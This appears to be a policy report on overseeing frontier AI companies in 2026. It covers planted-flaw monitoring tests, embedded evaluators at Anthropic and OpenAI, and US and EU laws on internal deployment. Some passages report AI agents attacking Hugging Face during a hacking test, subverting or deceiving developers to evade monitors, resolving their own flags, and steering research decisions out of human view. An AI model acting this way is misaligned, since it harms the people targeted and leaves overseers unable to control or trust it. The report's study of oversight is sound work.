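Planted flaws have limits too. Reviewers and AI models may behave better when they suspect a test, which makes the catch rate look too high. A company would also have to show human reviewers 300 planted flaws, and see them catch every one, to be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%. At Anthropic's present rate of 50 transcripts a week, that would take up six weeks of review. A company could hire more reviewers for the test, but it would then be measuring a better system than the one it normally uses.

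Companies would also report the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy, which would expose delays like the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to stop its run in September. But a manager could improve these figures by closing flags hastily or setting the monitors to raise fewer. Pressure to shorten these times might even speed up handoff, because the quickest way to deal with a flag is to let another AI agent do it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to separately report the flags that agents resolve. None of these times would cover actions that no monitor flagged.

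Finally, each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a large training run, using a new model internally or weakening the monitoring of agents. It would also disclose any case where an agent made one of these decisions. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

A signature does not show that a person made the decision. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time, an example of automation bias. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the people responsible reject. That could work for routine approvals, but a company may make only a few decisions a year about its largest training runs, too few to yield a meaningful rejection rate. Agents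 could also steer research through hundreds of small choices that are not on any list of decisions reserved for people, so that by the time a reserved decision reaches a person, only one option looks sensible.

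## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

METR could estimate the pace of Anthropic's research because its staff worked inside the company and saw records that outsiders normally don't see. An outside assessor with this kind of access, close to an employee's, is called an embedded evaluator. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026. The arrangements that followed differ in what evaluators may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release.

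### Testing a model and examining a company

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release, often in a hurry. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

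Even 20 days of testing a finished model would miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the danger also comes from a company's procedures. Suppose a company claims its monitors watch every agent. Someone who has only the model can't check this, but an embedded evaluator can compare the list of running agents with the monitoring records and ask an engineer about any that are missing.

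OpenAI tried hosting outside evaluators on a small scale when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

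### From a promise to contracts

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He feared that AI was starting to build its own successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wanted governments to seek wider agreements.

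Embedded evaluators were the first step in Amodei's plan, because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can verify it. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlighted Amodei's admission that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

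Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025).

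METR's arrangement followed on 15 October. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, although the company says it generally tries to share details when the stakes justify it. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

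METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

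### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
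- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that have the most detailed published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
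| What they see | Most internal systems | Agreed models, code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety cases |
| Whom they may question | Staff, much as a colleague would | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What they may publish | Their findings, minus narrow categories agreed in advance | Two reports, minus confidential information | A report on released models only, minus non-public information |

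Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

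The assessments also cover less than Amodei proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission, because OpenAI's worst known failures in 2026 included ignored alerts and slow shutdowns, which no test of a model would reveal.

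Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, even though those results matter most for a seed AI. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but the committee's power to halt a release may be of little use if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more ambitious study, which will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The design is useful because a single clear example could refute the second or third claim. Finding no example would be much weaker evidence that those claims are true, especially when OpenAI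 chooses which models and periods Apollo may examine.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work.

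Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

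The terms announced later largely match these answers, so the companies either softened their position or had already been offering better terms to some evaluators. One of the sources said the talks with Anthropic had progressed by 8 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace was conducted under broader redaction rights, so it does not show how the narrower rights will work.

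A company can still weaken a report without vetoing it. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but OpenAI would be least willing to confirm an employee's account of misconduct. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits the report's conclusions.

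The access evaluators are given can also affect a report before they write it. In their Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had noticed gaps in the data. If the investigation had ended after two days, as first planned, they would have had to work from the incomplete set.

### Money, selection and later jobs

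On 18 September a group of evaluators and researchers published the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them the same access as highly privileged employees and protect them from retaliation. They also said an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition at Anthropic.

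Some signatories work for METR or Transluce, which could benefit from a rule that excluded a large consulting firm, but their argument is still sound. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Accenture could likewise lose more from a damaged partnership than Faculty could earn from a good evaluation.

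OpenAI does not pay Transluce and covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. METR, also unpaid, disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it gets free access to their models and works on unreleased ones. A non-profit that needs access for its research can therefore depend on a company without receiving any money from it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators in every arrangement they have announced. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest when factories could no longer choose them, though the new system also changed auditors' pay and added repeat checks. OpenAI goes further and approves the individual members of Transluce's team. It has good reason to screen them for security risks, but it could use the same power to keep out a harsh critic. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI declined,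 and could do the same for people OpenAI rejected.

Goodfire shows how hard it can be to separate an evaluator from a business partner. OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its work at OpenAI still resembles a contractor's more than an auditor's.

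Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they assess, which could pay much better than a non-profit. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period protects independence only if it covers jobs at the company being assessed. A rule that only stopped evaluators from joining that company's rivals would protect trade secrets, but would make the company the easiest place for them to go next.

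### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing.

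Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

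OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), but it published no details.

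On 8 October the three researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to the evaluators.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own account. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was justified, because nobody outside the dispute knows which conversations were not allowed.

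OpenAI's November terms clarify the rules for employees on the approved list but make it harder for other employees to talk to Apollo's team. If someone who is not on the list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive. An unlisted employee who wanted to report a manager's misconduct would therefore risk alerting the company before making the report. Written rules on what staff may share, and a confidential way to share it, would protect employees without giving evaluators unlimited access to trade secrets.

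### How far to rely on evaluators

Deep access does not help much if nobody knows how to test for the danger. Anka Reuel, an AI evaluation researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that systems of many agents are harder still. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings tested, but he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Evaluators can therefore find evidence against some fears without being able to say that a system is safe.

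Embedded teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If six evaluators each read 25 randomly chosen transcripts of agents' work every working day, they would read 3,000 in four weeks. If none showed sabotage, they could be about 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than one transcript in 1,000. At a company whose agents produce 50 million transcripts a week, there could still be almost 50,000 cases a week.

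Evaluators can search much more material with AI agents, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More human evaluators would help, as would letting them choose which parts of the company to examine closely.

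The public may also read too much into a limited assessment. METR's published summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5 covers whether the model could speed up AI research, and states that it does not assess whether the model follows its intended goals. Someone who hears only that METR assessed the model could easily miss this limit. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

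Disclosing redactions helps readers judge how much evidence is missing, but not what that evidence would have shown. Disclosure works better if someone with authority sees the full report. The open letter's signatories wanted evaluators to have direct, unfiltered contact with company boards, and Transluce's right to approach OpenAI's safety committee partly provides this.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, who would rotate between companies. At a contribution rate of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, $100 billion of spending would yield $50 million. The arrangement would deal with the problems of companies choosing and paying their own evaluators, but a company could still refuse the evaluators access.

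They also wanted evaluators to be formally accredited. An accrediting body could already check evaluators' security, technical skills and conflicts of interest, but it would have more trouble certifying their methods while researchers disagree about which tests predict how a model will behave. A premature standard could add to the false reassurance, because companies might treat a pass as proof of safety.

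None of these reforms would let an evaluator stop a dangerous run. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, although it accepts the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish its concerns, but Anthropic decides what to do about them.

A duty to report serious findings to a government agency would bring the two roles closer. The duty would have to override confidentiality agreements and set a short deadline, because a finding about an unreleased model could be out of date before a public report appeared. The agency would also need the power to act. In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder.

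## What laws and governments can require

An outside evaluator can warn people about a dangerous model, but if the company disagrees, only a government can force it to report more, pay a fine or stop. In November 2026, California and the European Union (EU) had binding laws on frontier developers, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027. Legislators designed all three mainly around public release. California and New York also require some reporting on internal deployment, but it is still unclear whether EU law covers internal deployment.

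### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's four main duties for developers: publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model before outsiders can use it, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

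New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which became law in December 2025, repeats much of SB 53. The EU's AI Act is far broader and places special duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet those duties.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10^25 operations |
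| Reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Disputed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Outside evaluators in most cases, under the code |
| Whistleblowers protected | Staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents | No provision of its own | Workers who report breaches, under general EU rules |
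| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Power to order a halt | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the market |

All three use computing power to decide which models to cover, as Hibbard's 2003 draft did, but they count the operations used in training instead of operations per second.

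The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, whereas California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. SB 53 probably works more through publicity than through fines. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that California makes companies publish information that EU law sends directly to regulators. Anyone can compare a published promise with what the company does, although a company may tell a regulator more in confidence.

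*California SB 53* (2025) requires companies to describe their precautions but does not set a minimum standard for those precautions. The California Legislature finds in the law that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care".

### Auditors and whistleblowers

On 9 September 2026, California took a step towards outside checks on AI when Newsom signed two more bills. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 also described audits against an "advanced safety standard" and a state commission on AI safety. That version required auditors to demonstrate expertise before the state would designate them.

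These laws could help with accrediting evaluators, but a register does not oblige anyone to hire an auditor. Accreditation alone also does not make reports reliable, as the factory audits in Gujarat showed.

Without routine audits, officials depend heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 requires large developers to let certain staff report concerns anonymously within the company, and to give those staff monthly updates on the investigation. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a problem while working on a training run might not qualify. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, though New York's general labour law protects some employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

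SB 53's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. The law covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people in the company with the power to act, but it does not mention outside evaluators. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said the company had objected to their contacts with such organisations. Even if those contacts were the reason for the dismissals, SB 53 might not have protected them. A state that wants embedded evaluators to find problems could also protect disclosures to them.

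### Whether EU law reaches inside a company

The AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers a model that only its developer uses. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (first posted in December 2025), Pistillo (2026) finds good arguments that the Act covers such a model but treats the question as open.

The strongest argument starts from the rule that the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The duties for general-purpose models start only when a model is on the market. But according to recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into an AI system and put that system into service. An AI research agent needs tools, computing power and access to code, so the developer has nearly always built the model into a system.

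Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have the odd result that the Act covers a company's weaker internal AI systems but exempts those built on its most capable models.

Companies could rely on several exceptions. The Act does not apply to AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. To distinguish this from product research, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which treats small amounts of a substance under controlled conditions differently from product development. The exception would probably cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that makes training the next commercial model more efficient.

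Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. Scientific projects can be enormous, like the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made for purely scientific reasons may end up in a product.

Another exception covers research and development before a system goes into service. For a seed AI, the Act might therefore cover the model that directs a training run, because the company is already using it, but not the training run itself.

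Recital 97 also exempts a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might argue that AI research is such a process. That argument seems weak when the research produces the company's next product, but a court could accept it.

For an American company, geography may be a bigger obstacle to EU oversight. The Act may apply if the company's staff in Europe use the model or its output, but if everyone who uses the model works in California, it is much harder to argue that the company has put it into service in the EU.

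### What officials would not see

In a January analysis, Kwon and Casper compared the three laws and a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that important terms were unclear, that assessments could quickly go out of date, and that regulators knew far less than the companies.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, how long they use the model or how much the company relies on its work. The federal bill has a larger gap. Its ban on unapproved deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could legally use a very capable system internally for years under that ban.

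Timing is a problem because companies can change internal models continuously. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, even if no single change looked important. The state laws let the company set its own criteria for when a change requires disclosure. The EU's code requires a new assessment when certain changes make the old safety argument unreliable, but the company decides whether that has happened.

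Regulators also may not know that a model exists, in which case the power to demand its code or test results doesn't help. New York partly solves this by making large developers register with its Department of Financial Services and renew the registration every two years, but the register doesn't identify their internal models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in.

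Even the quarterly reports show officials very little. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers submit them in confidence. The law requires only summaries, not the underlying test data, so officials would have no independent way to check whether a summary was accurate.

In April 2026 Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed what the reports should contain. They include models that the company also sells, because the same model may have more access and do riskier work inside the company. Their questions fall into four groups:

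- Capabilities: how does the model differ from the public ones, and how well does it do on tests of AI research?
- Use: what work does it do, for how long does it run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Safeguards: what monitors the model, and has anyone tried to make it fool the monitors?
- Governance: who may use the model, what uses does the company forbid, and what will it do if the model misbehaves?

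The question about changes to the training process matters most for a seed AI, because it concerns the step at which one model shapes the next. Answering it also requires a number that an auditor could check.

A public report that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research might push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties and publish summaries. They also suggest updating test scores after every major internal change, or at least every 90 days. This would make the state reports much more useful, but officials would still need someone to verify the answers.

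### A model that trains its successor

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 a company lets an unreleased model direct the training of its successor, and nothing visibly goes wrong. The company operates in both states, has staff in Europe and has signed the EU's code.

| Official body | What it would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the company's assessment of the risk from internal use | Normally within three months |
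| New York's Department of Financial Services | That the company is a frontier developer | Already known from the register |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | A summary like California's | Within three months |
| EU's AI Office | The company's general safety procedures | Already known from its safety framework |
| EU's AI Office | Detailed test results for the unreleased model | Only if the model counts as on the market |

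No official has to approve the decision, and officials may not hear of it before training begins. If the quarterly summaries were due on 31 March, California and New York would receive them 86 days after the handover. Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so the successor could be nearly finished by then. SB 53 also lets a company propose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries.

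The summary might not mention the handover, because it covers the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. If the company concluded that the risk was low, an official might read only that the company used AI for research under appropriate supervision. SB 813 and AB 1405 would add information if the company hired an auditor and asked the auditor to examine this decision. Otherwise, an official might learn the details only when the company released the successor and published a report on it.

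An employee could report to the California attorney general on the first day, but SB 53 would protect them only if they had a relevant safety role and reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaking the law or creating a serious danger.

The incident rules would give officials information sooner if something went wrong, but they leave room for judgement. Under SB 53, most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody and were taking part in a hacking test. A company could reasonably doubt that it had to report a similar attack, even though officials need that kind of warning.

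### Powers to stop a company

None of the three laws lets an official stop a training run inside a company. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model on the market, but that power does not clearly extend to stopping work on the model's successor.

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create emergency powers. Both date from 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Pistillo and colleagues summarise who could act:

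- Under the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced with five co-sponsors, the Secretary of Commerce would have emergency authority. The bill would also require safety frameworks and provide for independent verification organisations.
- Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu introduced with Nathaniel Moran, the authority would go to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

Both were still pending in November 2026. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, although members could reintroduce them.

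The choice of department matters. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so its secretary could face the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and restrain nuclear power. The Homeland Security Department has a clearer duty to protect the public but less experience evaluating AI models.

The finding required to justify an order and the speed of any review matter just as much. An official who had to prove imminent catastrophe might never have enough evidence to act, while one who needed only suspicion could use an order to punish a company for political reasons. Aviation law offers a possible compromise. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an emergency and suspends an airline's certificate, the order can take effect at once. The airline can then ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there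 is an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. An AI law could work similarly, with judges and technical experts who already have permission to see confidential evidence.

Officials also can't use emergency powers effectively unless they know which company to stop. OpenAI did not identify the agents that attacked Hugging Face as its own until a week after the attack had ended, so no official could have ordered it to stop them in time.

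In August 2026 Representative George Whitesides introduced a more modest proposal, a bipartisan bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves. Monitoring could help an official with emergency powers find a dangerous project, but it would not stop one by itself.

### The accord, the inquiry and the letter

The White House has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Pistillo and colleagues cite the accord and an order that Newsom signed on 18 September as signs of government interest in embedded evaluators.

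The accord could still have some effect. A company that publicly promises an audit and then refuses one will have to explain why, though the promise is weaker if the company picks its own auditor.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger legal powers. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can demand internal documents and act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It is therefore well placed to pursue a company that falsely claims to monitor all its agents, but would have a weaker case against one that honestly described a reckless plan and then carried it out.

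Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's similarly titled essay, employees of frontier AI companies published an open statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pistillo and colleagues count 1,386 signatories, the first of them John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The count is weak evidence of what most employees think, because signatories chose themselves and some who agreed may not have signed because they feared for their jobs.

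### The argument over binding rules

Trump argues against binding rules mainly on grounds of competition and cost. The Associated Press reported that he promised in September never to "stifle" AI, and he has said that the United States will not slow down. In an executive order of December 2025, he argued that different rules in 50 states would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He has also suggested that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs.

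The most demanding duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the worry about start-ups, though reasonable for AI laws in general, has little force against these two. The worry about foreign competitors is more serious, since a country that stopped alone might let a less careful one take the lead. But this worry applies mainly to licences and orders to stop, because a duty to send regulators a report would hardly slow a large company down. Relying on the president's judgement does not solve the problem of information, because even a wise president cannot respond to a decision that nobody has reported.

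The strongest argument for binding rules is also about competition. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because its rivals had not made the same promise. A law that bound every American developer would remove much of this problem, but not competition from China. Laws are also harder to revise than company policies, which makes them more reliable but can leave a bad rule in place for years.

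Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. A law could, for example, require Anthropic to show officials the evidence it redacted from METR's study.

Yudkowsky's old challenge to name one enforceable regulation is now easier to meet, at least for reporting requirements. A useful rule would require developers to notify an agency before an unreleased model directs a training run above a set amount of computing power. Large runs take weeks of planning and already need human approval, so a developer would know early enough to give notice. Inspectors could compare the notices with the developer's computing records, and the agency could ask for the safety case before training began.

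Defining "directs" would be hard, but without a clear definition the rule would be as vague as the word "extensively" in the state laws. The automation levels that Anthropic already uses are a starting point, and California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require similar reporting. A legislature could set the trigger at the level where AI completes most of a task and people only supervise and approve, provided that someone other than the company checked the rating.
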